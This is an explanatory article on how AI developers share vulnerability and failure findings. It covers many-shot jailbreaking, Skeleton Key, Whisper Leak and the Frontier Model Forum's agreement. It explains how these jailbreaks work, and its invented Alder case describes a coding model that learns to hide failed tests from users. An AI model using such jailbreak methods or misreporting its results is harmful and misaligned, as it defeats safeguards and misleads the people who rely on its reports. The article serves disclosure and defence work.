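# Notifying other AI developers of vulnerabilities and failure causes they may share

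## What one developer can tell another about a failure

When an AI company finds a weakness in one of its models, or works out why a model misbehaved, the finding may also apply to other companies' models, because competing developers start from similar designs, train in similar ways and share some suppliers. Software companies have faced a similar problem for decades, and they have organisations that pass on reports of security holes and public catalogues that list them. AI developers have begun to borrow these arrangements and add their own. The arrangements differ in what information is shared, who receives it, how quickly they receive it, and whether any recipient rechecks a model as a result.

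### Terms

A *notice* here is a message from one developer to another about a vulnerability or cause of failure they may share. The *recipient* is the developer that gets the notice and has to decide whether it applies to its own models.

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) defines it a little more widely, as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to break a security policy, written or unwritten. Much of what goes wrong with AI models involves no attacker, so *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the word *flaw* for unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest category, covering problems with or without malice, whether or not they have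 caused harm. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures jailbreaks by comparing a model's response to a plainly hazardous request with its response to an adversarially reworded version.

The *symptom* of a failure is the harmful or unexpected behaviour that someone observed. A *diagnosis* explains what caused it, specifically enough for someone else to look for the same cause. For example, a model might give dangerous advice in Welsh because its safety training contained no Welsh. The advice is the symptom, and the lack of Welsh counts as a diagnosis because another developer can check its own training data for the same gap.

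A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks it down into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. On that view, evidence that arrives after release also counts, including evidence from someone else's failure. *Reassessment* means rechecking an existing safety claim against such evidence.

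The remaining terms come from software security. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling the affected suppliers privately and giving them time to respond before publication. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has run this process for software since 1988, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out the steps. An *embargo* is the agreed period during which the finding stays private. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* describes it as an informal agreement, not a contract, which should last between a few days and a few months and becomes more likely to fail as more people join and more time passes. *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public system that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. One purpose, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, is to let professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue. An *ISAC*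 (information sharing and analysis centre) is a body through which companies in one sector exchange security information. The National Council of ISACs has 28 member organisations.

### How two developers come to share a cause

Flaws often *transfer*, meaning that an attack or failure found in one model also occurs in another. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) gives this as a reason why fixing flaws is urgent. But two models can fail in the same way for different reasons, so a developer notified of a flaw also needs to know whether the models share its cause if it wants to fix its own.

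Sometimes the cause of a failure is a property of the models themselves. Large language models are useful largely because they learn from examples in the prompt, and an attacker can exploit this ability by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour (many-shot jailbreaking). Spring and colleagues discuss an older case, a CERT/CC notice which warned that an attacker can make any classifier trained by gradient descent misclassify. Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training a neural network by many small corrections. When the cause is this general, a notification could go to almost every developer, and none of them can simply remove the property.

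A shared training practice can have the same effect even when developers share no component. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well. Many developers want the grader to ignore the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Safety staff would then lose a way of spotting misbehaviour. In its *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had let the reward function see this reasoning by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, as well as two earlier models. By early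 May OpenAI had disclosed accidental grading of the same kind in several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and credited the discovery to a new automated system. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that OpenAI had run the system over past training runs, and does not mention Anthropic's disclosure as the reason for doing so. The two companies evidently had the same problem, but nothing in these accounts suggests that either learned of it from the other.

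The last route is a common supplier. A programming error in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, reaches every company that builds on the affected version. Shared data can also spread a problem, though this is harder to show. Spring and colleagues describe a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two person-detection models, both trained on a public image collection called COCO. They leave open whether an identifier for the weakness belongs on the trained models, the training framework or the data, so the shared data is only a suspected cause. A firm that builds or runs tests for several developers could also pass the same mistake to all of them. Suppliers usually know who their customers are, which makes it easier for them to send notices.

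### From one company's failure to another's reassessment

Before a failure at one company can change what another company believes about its own model, the first company has to detect the failure, diagnose it and notify others. A recipient then has to check its own models, revise any safety claim that the check undermines, and report back what it found.

Anthropic trained three models without noticing an error that affected 8% of episodes. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught it. At that error rate, a random sample of 100 would miss the error only about once in 4,000 tries. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and the same audit would miss an error that rare about 99 times in 100.

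How easily a developer can diagnose a failure depends heavily on the type of cause. A mistake in grading code can be traced to a specific place in the code. For attacks that exploit how trained models work in general, Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers could not isolate root causes and did not know which lines of code to change. A developer that has suppressed the symptom in its own model may also see little reason to keep looking for the cause, and it can then only describe the symptom to other developers.

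Notification breaks down partly because the finder may not know whom to tell. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) recommends asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one, but its web edition says the question has no good answer for gradient descent. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists unknown downstream suppliers and incompatible disclosure policies among the problems that arise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that several parties may each have a part in dealing with one AI failure. Yet outside researchers often tell a single developer, according to Longpre and Appel, and Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive flaw reports do not pass them on by default. The handful of companies that train the largest models have few others to notify. For them the obstacle is more likely to be unwillingness,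 since those others are competitors.

The results of a check can be less reassuring than they look. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the affected graders' scores, and that its measure of how well monitors can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer considered this moderately strong evidence and estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by news of the error. The remaining concern was about small effects. For example, a model might mention a dangerous aim in one affected attempt out of a thousand, and the grader might mark down only those attempts. Over a very large training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the aim without any change in the overall measure.

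What a recipient should then revise depends on the basis for its safety claims. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so the grading error left most of the report's argument intact. A company whose safety case depended on monitors reading the chain of thought would have to revise far more in response to the same error. It can do so only if someone has recorded which claims depend on which assumptions and the company is willing to weaken a claim that supports a product already on sale.

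Reporting back is the easiest step to skip, because the recipient already has what it needed. Without a reply, the sender cannot tell whether the recipient looked and found nothing or never looked, and does not learn whether the diagnosis holds anywhere else.

### An invented example: three notices about hidden test failures

The companies and figures in this example are invented. Alder trains a coding model by reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, runs tests on it and finishes with a summary for the user. The grader should base its score on the test log, but because of an error it uses the summary. A summary that leaves out a failed test therefore scores better than an honest one, and over thousands of attempts the model learns to leave failures out. Alder claims in its safety case that engineers can rely on these summaries when they choose what to review by hand. After a customer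 notices a missing failure, Alder traces the omission to the grader and decides to write to Birch, a competitor.

Real models have shown similar behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting gaps in the measure instead of doing the intended task. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites one benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such gaps in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey treats the comparison as suggestive because it covers a single family of models.

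Alder could send only the symptom, which is that its coding model sometimes reports that all tests passed when some had failed. Birch can then compare a sample of its own model's summaries with the logs. The notice is useful if Birch finds the same problem, but Birch learns little from a clean sample, because it does not know which tasks trigger the behaviour or how often it occurs. Alder has admitted to an embarrassing defect that Birch's sales staff could mention to customers, but it has revealed nothing about how it trains its model.

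Alder could also send 200 coding problems, each with one deliberately wrong test that no correct program can pass, and report that its model hid the failure in 46 of them. (*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 problems with incorrect tests in a similar way, but to teach models to cheat and study the result.) Birch could then test its own model on the same problems. If the model hid 30 failures, it would have the same symptom, though perhaps from another cause. If it hid none, that would suggest, with 95% confidence, a true rate below about 1.5% on problems like these, which at 100,000 such tasks a day still allows up to 1,500 hidden failures a day. The result would not apply to other kinds of task. Alder reveals more by sharing the problems and its result, since Birch learns Alder's failure rate and something of how Alder tests its models. The problems also lose their value as a test if anyone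 trains on them.

If the notice also gives the cause, Birch learns that the grader scored the model's own summary instead of the test log. Birch can then search its reward code for the same mistake, even for a model that is still in training and has shown no symptom. It can also change only the summaries in saved attempts and grade them again. If the scores change, the grader is reading the summaries. Redwood Research suggests the same experiment for finding graders that can see a chain of thought. If Birch finds no such grader, it can rule out this cause of the symptom, but there may be others, so the 200 problems are still worth running.

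Disclosing the cause also reveals the most to a competitor. Birch learns how Alder scores coding tasks and that Alder's review of its reward code missed an error. Alder can leave out the scale of the training and the mix of tasks, but Birch may need those facts to judge how much damage this kind of error does. In the OpenAI case, Redwood Research called the scale of reinforcement learning the most important fact missing from the published account, and OpenAI had left it out as commercially sensitive. Academic researchers can avoid some of this problem by writing two versions. In *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), the affected companies received prompts, responses and descriptions of the mechanism, while the public received a sanitised set. This keeps dangerous detail from attackers, but it doesn't help Alder, because the private version would go to a competitor.

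### Why software practice fits only partly

A software supplier that finds faulty code can often name the products and versions that contain it. Spring and colleagues give the example of a web server running Apache 2.2.31. A simple lookup shows that this version has a known vulnerability, so nobody has to attack the server to find out whether it is affected. The owner then installs a newer version, which removes the faulty code.

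AI models have no comparable lookup. Suppliers rarely reveal which model or algorithm a product uses, and Spring and colleagues expected some people to argue that a public identifier would expose a trade secret. Models also can't be divided cleanly into affected and unaffected, because their behaviour is probabilistic. The same prompt may get nine refusals and then a harmful answer. As Cattell and colleagues point out, users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is useful. For this reason, Longpre and Appel want flaw reports to include how often the bad output appears.

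The remedy is also less definite than deleting a faulty line of code. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture and redefining its purpose. Developers who run their models as online services can at least change them for every customer at once, but customers often cannot see which version they are using, and after the change nobody outside the company can reproduce the original failure.

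Grading errors fall somewhere between the two. A developer can fix the faulty grader like any other bug in code, but a model already trained with it keeps whatever it learned. The closest equivalent to patching that model is to repeat the training and compare the results. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score was unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

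## Many-shot jailbreaking and other attacks reported to several developers before publication

On 2 April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that worked on its own models and its competitors', and said it had already briefed other developers privately. The technique, many-shot jailbreaking, exploits the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's post announcing the research, puts that limit at about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay. By the time of the post, some models could take in 1,000,000 tokens, roughly several long novels. An attacker can fill this space with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then add a harmful request at the end. The model still refuses after a handful of examples, but after a few hundred it tends to continue the pattern and answer.

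### Evidence for a shared cause

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind the post, compared five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. The researchers used yes-or-no questions that probe for malign traits such as psychopathy, and about 128 examples were enough to make every model give the malign answers. Google was also offering very long inputs by then, but the researchers left out Google DeepMind's models because these did not expose the probabilities that the comparison needed.

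Most of the other experiments used Claude 2.0 alone. On requests involving violence, deception, discrimination or regulated goods, the attack never worked with five examples and worked consistently with 256. It still worked when the layout or language of the examples changed, so a filter that recognises one layout would not be enough. The examples did not have to match the topic of the final request, provided they were varied.

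The comparison alone establishes only a common symptom. The argument for a shared cause comes from the way the attack strengthened as the prompt grew. Anil and colleagues measured how unlikely each model found a given harmful response after n examples, and fitted this curve:

−(average of log P) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful response, C sets the model's initial resistance, α sets how fast that resistance falls as examples accumulate, and K is a constant. When K is zero, the curve is a power law, so each doubling of n cuts the left-hand side by the same proportion. All five models followed a power law once the prompt contained enough examples.

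The same kind of curve appeared in harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, where examples in the prompt help a model answer correctly. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence that the attack relies on in-context learning, the ordinary ability to pick up a task from examples. They also described a simplified mathematical model, based on a known component of language models, that produces such power laws. They left it to later work to test whether real models behave that way.

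Although very general, this diagnosis gives a recipient two practical leads. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, so an attack on them needed fewer harmful ones. A developer should therefore check again whenever it builds a bigger model or allows longer inputs. Because a developer can also read the probabilities inside its own model, it can fit the curve on fairly short prompts, where harmful answers are still too rare to count, and estimate the prompt length at which the attack will work.

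### Why more safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues first measured how well the attack worked during Anthropic's standard safety training, then tried training against the attack specifically. In one version, they fine-tuned a model on harmless answers to attacks of up to ten examples and tested it on attacks of up to 30. In another, they trained an early version of Claude Instant with reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten examples. Each time, training raised C, making the model more resistant to attacks with few examples, but left α almost unchanged.

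As an invented example, suppose that C is 10, α is 0.5 and K is zero. The typical probability of the harmful response is about 1 in 22,000 with one example in the prompt and 54% with 256. Now suppose that safety training doubles C to 20. The probability after one example drops to about 1 in 485 million, so the training would look excellent in any test with short prompts. But the probability is still 29% after 256 examples, and it returns to 54% after 1,024. An attacker can therefore offset the training with a prompt four times as long, if the input limit allows it.

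Anil and colleagues acknowledged that a delay of this size might be enough for a company that caps the length of its inputs. They also found that combining the attack with other known jailbreaks shortens the prompt it needs, which undoes part of the training's benefit. Capping inputs at a few thousand tokens would have ended the problem, but Anthropic did not want to take long inputs away from its users.

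Changing the prompt before the model reads it worked better. The attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded 61% of the time on deception requests with 205 examples. Putting examples of refusals at the front of the prompt reduced this to 54%, and placing a written warning about jailbreaks both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anthropic quoted the 2% figure in its post, but it comes from a single category of request, and Anil and colleagues had not yet tested whether the warnings made the model worse at ordinary work. Anthropic said it had some mitigations running on its own systems but did not say whether this was one of them.

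### What Anthropic disclosed about the briefing

Anthropic's post describes the briefing in two sentences, which say that it had "briefed other AI developers about this vulnerability in advance" and had confidentially shared the details with many researchers in academia and at competing companies. The post does not name the companies or date the briefing, so how much notice they had is unknown. The version of GPT-4 in the experiments dates from November 2023, so any briefing that included the GPT-4 results came less than five months before publication. A briefing based only on the Claude results could have come earlier.

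It is also unclear what the notice contained. Anthropic knew that models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral had failed the test and that fine-tuning was a poor remedy. "The details" could include these findings or only a description of the attack. Either way, Google would have needed to run its own test. Anthropic did not report whether any recipient replied, reproduced the attack, changed a model or revised a safety claim.

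### What other developers did next

Meta is the clearest public example of a competitor acting on the finding. In July 2024, less than four months after Anthropic's post, it released *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which warns that models with long inputs are vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking unless developers take specific measures. Meta fine-tuned its models on examples of safe behaviour in prompts that contained unsafe demonstrations. It then built a test based on Anil and colleagues' own and ran it on Llama 3 405B and two unnamed competing systems. Meta reported that the fine-tuning effectively neutralised attacks of up to 256 examples, with little or no increase in needless refusals.

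Meta's result does not contradict Anthropic's. If training pushes the point of failure past 256 examples, a test that stops at 256 cannot show whether the training prevented the attack or only raised the number of examples it needs. Meta's test also ended with a request unrelated to the examples before it, and Anil and colleagues had found that a change of topic can defeat the attack when the examples are too narrow. Meta's discussion of long inputs cites the published paper and does not mention a private briefing. Meta may have had one and started work early, or it may have read the paper when it came out in April.

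OpenAI also tested the attack on its own o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason before answering, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). In the main many-shot experiments, the models had to solve arithmetic or mathematics problems despite planted text meant to push them towards a wrong answer, such as 42 for every question. The attack succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, though OpenAI had not trained them against it. The improvement was most reliable on tasks like these, which have a right answer. On requests for harmful information, where even human judges disagree about what breaks the rules, a different attack often produced wording that worked however long the model reasoned.

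Independent tests suggest that many-shot jailbreaking had become less effective by 2026 but still sometimes worked. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 39.5% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. (They give the number of examples behind the Llama figure as 32 in one place and 64 in another.) Success rates generally rose with longer prompts, even on more resistant models such as DeepSeek-V3, which reached 12.1% at 256 examples. All of these models were older ones by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that companies were then releasing.

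The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim to have neutralised the attack, since Llama-3.1-8B is a smaller model from the same family. The two teams used different requests and models, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a customer would have been wrong to assume that Meta's statement covered the whole family.

The many-shot attack succeeded 10% of the time against each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same requests, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded 46% and 57% of the time, respectively. Neither model was generally hard to manipulate through a long exchange, so OpenAI and Google may have built defences specifically against the many-shot attack. Chen and colleagues did not investigate this. Even if the companies did build such defences, they could have learned of the attack from the public paper rather than from the advance notice.

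Research on defences has also continued. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) combined fine-tuning with input cleaning. Each helped a little, and together they greatly weakened the attack without spoiling the model's ability to learn from harmless examples, though the test covered only one small model. Panickssery had also worked on the original paper. Chen and colleagues added a single fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, which cut the attack's success rate below 5% on all four of their main models. The effect depended heavily on position, since on Llama-3.1-8B the success rate was 58% with the example at the start of the prompt and 4.2% with it at the end. This may help explain why, in the 2024 results, refusals at the front of the prompt hardly worked while warnings on both sides did, although the warnings also differed from the refusals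 in content.

### Publishing early or holding back

Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing when it did. It wanted a fix soon and expected one to come faster if more researchers worked on the problem. It had already told many people about the attack in confidence, and it hoped to encourage a culture in which developers share such exploits openly. It also thought someone else would probably discover the attack soon, because the method was simple, researchers had already described versions that used short prompts, and long inputs were attracting attention. It judged that the models available then did not pose truly catastrophic risks but that future ones might, so it was better to work on jailbreaks early.

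The case against publishing starts with the attack's simplicity. Anil and colleagues conceded that malicious users could easily adopt it, and they thought it possible that nobody would ever fully prevent it. When they published, they had shown that fine-tuning was not enough, and their best defence had unknown side effects. Any developer that Anthropic had not briefed learned of the problem on the same day as the attackers. Exposure was limited, however, because the basic attack worked only through the programming interface that developers use. Consumer chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

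An embargo is most useful when recipients can use the time to fix something. A few more months might have allowed developers to build and test filters, but would not have removed in-context learning from their models, and many people already knew about the attack. Publication also drew in people whom a private briefing would probably never have reached, such as Chen and colleagues, who published a defence two years later. On balance, Anthropic's decision to publish looks reasonable for April 2024. But the argument that the risk was limited weakens as jailbroken models become capable of more damage. A company that found a comparable attack on a much more capable model could not simply reuse that argument to justify publishing a working method before there was a tested defence.

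### Skeleton Key

A few months later, Microsoft handled a jailbreak of its own, Skeleton Key, in a similar way. The technique persuades a model to add to its rules rather than drop them, so that it answers harmful requests and attaches a warning instead of refusing. ITPro's *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs* reports that Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024. It worked on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, so all six companies had reason to want to be notified. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) covered the public disclosure in June.

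Microsoft stated in its post that it had shared the findings with other AI providers through responsible disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. It had also protected the models it manages on its Azure cloud service with Prompt Shields, a filter that detects and blocks such attacks. Microsoft did not name the providers in that statement, and a list of vulnerable models does not prove that it notified each of their developers. The embargo was incomplete, because Microsoft had already covered the technique briefly in a talk at its Build conference, under the name Master Key. How much warning the providers had depends partly on whether Microsoft notified them before that talk.

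### Whisper Leak, where some of the responses are public

The fullest public record of recipients' responses concerns a privacy attack, not a jailbreak. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone who watches encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can often work out the topic of the conversation. The eavesdropper might be an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi. Most chatbots send their answers in small pieces as the model writes them. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size or arrival time, and the sequence of sizes and times varies with the topic.

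McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering as the topic to detect. They wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to every model they tested, and mixed the traffic with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the money laundering questions from the rest. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that if there were 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic, an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The projection extends a laboratory result to much larger traffic, and McDonald and Bar Or advised reading it cautiously.

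Nearly every provider sends answers piece by piece over the same kind of encryption, so the cause was common to the industry, but the severity of the leak varied widely. Amazon's and Google's models leaked much less than most, possibly because some services group several words into each piece. McDonald and Bar Or thought providers had probably adopted this grouping for efficiency, not privacy. The leak also depends more on the company that runs the service than on the one that trained the model. For example, the study included Meta's Llama models as hosted by Groq and Lambda, and a notice sent only to Meta would not have reached the people who could change how those services send answers.

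McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security response team. They sent technical descriptions and gave demonstrations to those who asked. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, in October. Other providers declined to act, for various reasons the paper does not give, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. McDonald and Bar Or held the paper back for about five months, until November, so that willing providers could finish their fixes.

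Even this record leaves the number of companies notified unclear. McDonald and Bar Or wrote that they had notified 28 providers, but the 28 models in their results come from only 11 hosts, so the number may be a count of models. However, the acknowledgements thank Meta, which is not among the 11, so they may have notified companies whose services they did not test. The four named fixes represent 36% of recipients if there were 11 and 14% if there were 28. Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw* noted that the researchers also chose not to identify the providers that had left the problem unfixed.

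Withholding those names spares the companies embarrassment and avoids pointing eavesdroppers to unprotected services. But it does little to stop a capable eavesdropper, who can test any service directly, and McDonald and Bar Or released their code and their results for each model. Customers of the seven other hosts might want to avoid sensitive subjects until their company acts, but they have no easy way to find out whether its service is protected.

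The fixes are partial. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random padding, meaningless text of varying length that disguises the size of each piece. On GPT-4o mini, as hosted by Microsoft, padding lowered the score of one type of classifier from 97.5% to 92.9%, on a scale where 100% means no mistakes. McDonald and Bar Or thought the remaining leak was unlikely to be a practical danger with current techniques, but warned that better attacks could change that. For xAI and Mistral, the paper gives the month of the fix but no measurement of its effect.

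Another research team had already described a related leak in 2024, and the internet company Cloudflare had started padding its own AI traffic that March. McDonald and Bar Or say their own notices, more than a year later, led OpenAI and Microsoft to add padding. Direct reports with results for each company's own service may have prompted a change that a published fix for a similar attack had not.

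### What an outsider can check

Whisper Leak is good evidence that a one-off private notice can get several competitors to repair a shared weakness before attackers read about it. The circumstances were favourable because the recipients could add a known remedy to their services without retraining a model. Anthropic's briefing gave early notice of a problem that had no tested remedy, so even a diligent recipient might have made little progress by 2 April.

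An outsider can test whether a published attack still works on a model, but the test doesn't show why. A model might resist the attack because its developer was briefed privately, because the developer responded to the public paper, or because of an unrelated general improvement. OpenAI's reasoning models, for example, became more resistant to many-shot jailbreaking without any training against it. If the date of the briefing were public, comparing model versions from before and after it would narrow the possibilities.

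Changes to safety claims are even harder to follow from outside, since a company can add a filter without revising its written assessment of the model. Neither Anthropic's post nor the Whisper Leak paper mentions a recipient that revised such an assessment. With little risk of helping attackers, the sender could publish the date of the notice, the number of recipients, and how many of them replied, tested their models or made a change. But the sender can only report what recipients tell it, and after a one-off briefing they have no duty to tell it anything unless they agreed to beforehand.

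## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Developers can agree in advance on what they will share and how recipients may use it, instead of negotiating each briefing separately. Six developers did so in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry. The Forum has described the kinds of information its members may exchange but has published much less about what they have exchanged and what they did afterwards.

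### Who belongs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that the founders wanted to promote safety research and best practices and were inviting other companies to join. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's announcement at the time. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members when he testified before a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

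There is no sign of a change since then. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its papers and news through the end of July 2026, includes no announcement of a new member. In November, officials from five of the six companies, all but Meta, endorsed the Forum's new severity scale for jailbreaks in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Meta's absence is not enough evidence to conclude that it has left.

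The members also govern the Forum, through a board with one representative from each company, most of them in policy or public affairs posts, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. To join, a company has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) at scale, that it has a track record of safety and that it intends to contribute. Requiring a safety record is sensible because members share working attacks, which a careless member could leak. But the requirement may also keep out the developers with the weakest safeguards, who would gain the most from a notice.

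### From the promises of 2023 to the agreement

Five days before the Forum's launch, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, which were the Forum's six current members and Inflection. The companies promised to work towards sharing information with each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. The promises were not legally binding and set no date for the sharing to begin.

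The Forum started with a similar mandate, to establish trusted and secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety and risks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* presented the March 2025 agreement as a result of that mandate and did not mention the White House. The two promises overlap so closely that the agreement can reasonably count as progress on both, but it was narrower than either because only the Forum's members could take part.

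The agreement came 20 months after the mandate. For about a year, the Forum had worked with its members' experts and lawyers to define what companies could share and to arrange legal protection, since competition law limits what rivals may tell each other. Meanwhile, it took the simpler step of helping members notify researchers at other member companies about findings from their own publications. These included several jailbreaks from Anthropic and reports from OpenAI on threats it had detected.

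The Forum did not name the jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether many-shot jailbreaking was one of them. When Anthropic published that attack in April 2024, the Forum had only three other members to notify. Anthropic had found that the attack worked on models from Meta, which joined the following month, and Mistral, which never joined.

### What members may share

The agreement covers three kinds of information, all of which must concern risks specific to frontier AI:

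- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws* may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make a model fail), data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) and other attempts to bypass safeguards.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members might share who is behind an attack, the route the attackers took, or technical traces that help others recognise them.
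- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, to offensive cyberattacks, and to model autonomy.

A recipient would use each kind of information differently. It can try a jailbreak on its own models immediately. It can use information about an attacker to decide what to look for in its logs. If it learns that a competitor's model has acquired a dangerous ability, it has reason to test its own models for the same ability, particularly any model about to reach a similar level.

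### Training errors and faulty tests

The Forum's examples are all attacks or dangerous capabilities. Many of the failures that developers might have in common involve neither an attacker nor a new capability. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally let graders see their models' chains of thought.

The general wording could still include such an error. A model that has learned to hide its reasoning arguably has a weakness that may compromise safety, and the Forum's definition does not explicitly require an attacker. But the list of examples ends with "other attempts to bypass model safeguards", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of deliberate acts. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's standing page on the agreement, keeps the same wording.

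A faulty test environment is harder to classify. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and mistakenly leaves the test computer connected to the internet. That is an ordinary configuration mistake, so it might not count as specific to frontier AI. If the model then broke into a real company's systems, the developer could share the event as evidence of a capability of concern. But the other members might learn only what the model did. They would also need to know about the open connection to check their own test environments.

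The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) partly supports a broader reading. It includes loss of control among the large-scale risks that call for better information flows, and it recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs too minor for a formal report. But it repeats the three categories without adding accidents to the examples. The public text therefore leaves unclear whether the agreement lets a member send a notice about a training error or a faulty test.

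That uncertainty could discourage companies from sending notices. The Forum warns that legal ambiguity about what companies can share may undermine their efforts to share it. For example, a lawyer who is unsure whether the agreement protects a message about a training error may advise against sending it.

The best-documented exchanges about accidental failures have been public. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its test records after OpenAI disclosed a security incident, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for publishing cases in which the company's models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. OpenAI also released six reports and named other AI developers among the readers it wanted to inform. Both companies belong to the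 Forum and may have shared more in private, but developers can read OpenAI's reports without being members or settling what the agreement covers.

### What the Forum says about the first year

On 16 February 2026 the Forum published *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report on the agreement. Members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. It planned to release more about this work later in the year.

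A repository of jailbreaks is useful because a developer can run every entry against a model, count how many succeed, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its safeguards. However, the repository does not include the reasons the jailbreaks work, so a developer could block every entry and still be vulnerable to a variation that nobody has added.

The Forum did not say how many vulnerabilities members had shared or how many companies had contributed. It described no individual case and did not report how long notices took to arrive or how quickly recipients responded. It said that the information had supported members' efforts to improve safety and security, but named no change to a model, safeguard or safety claim. In the May brief, the Forum went further and wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again gave no example.

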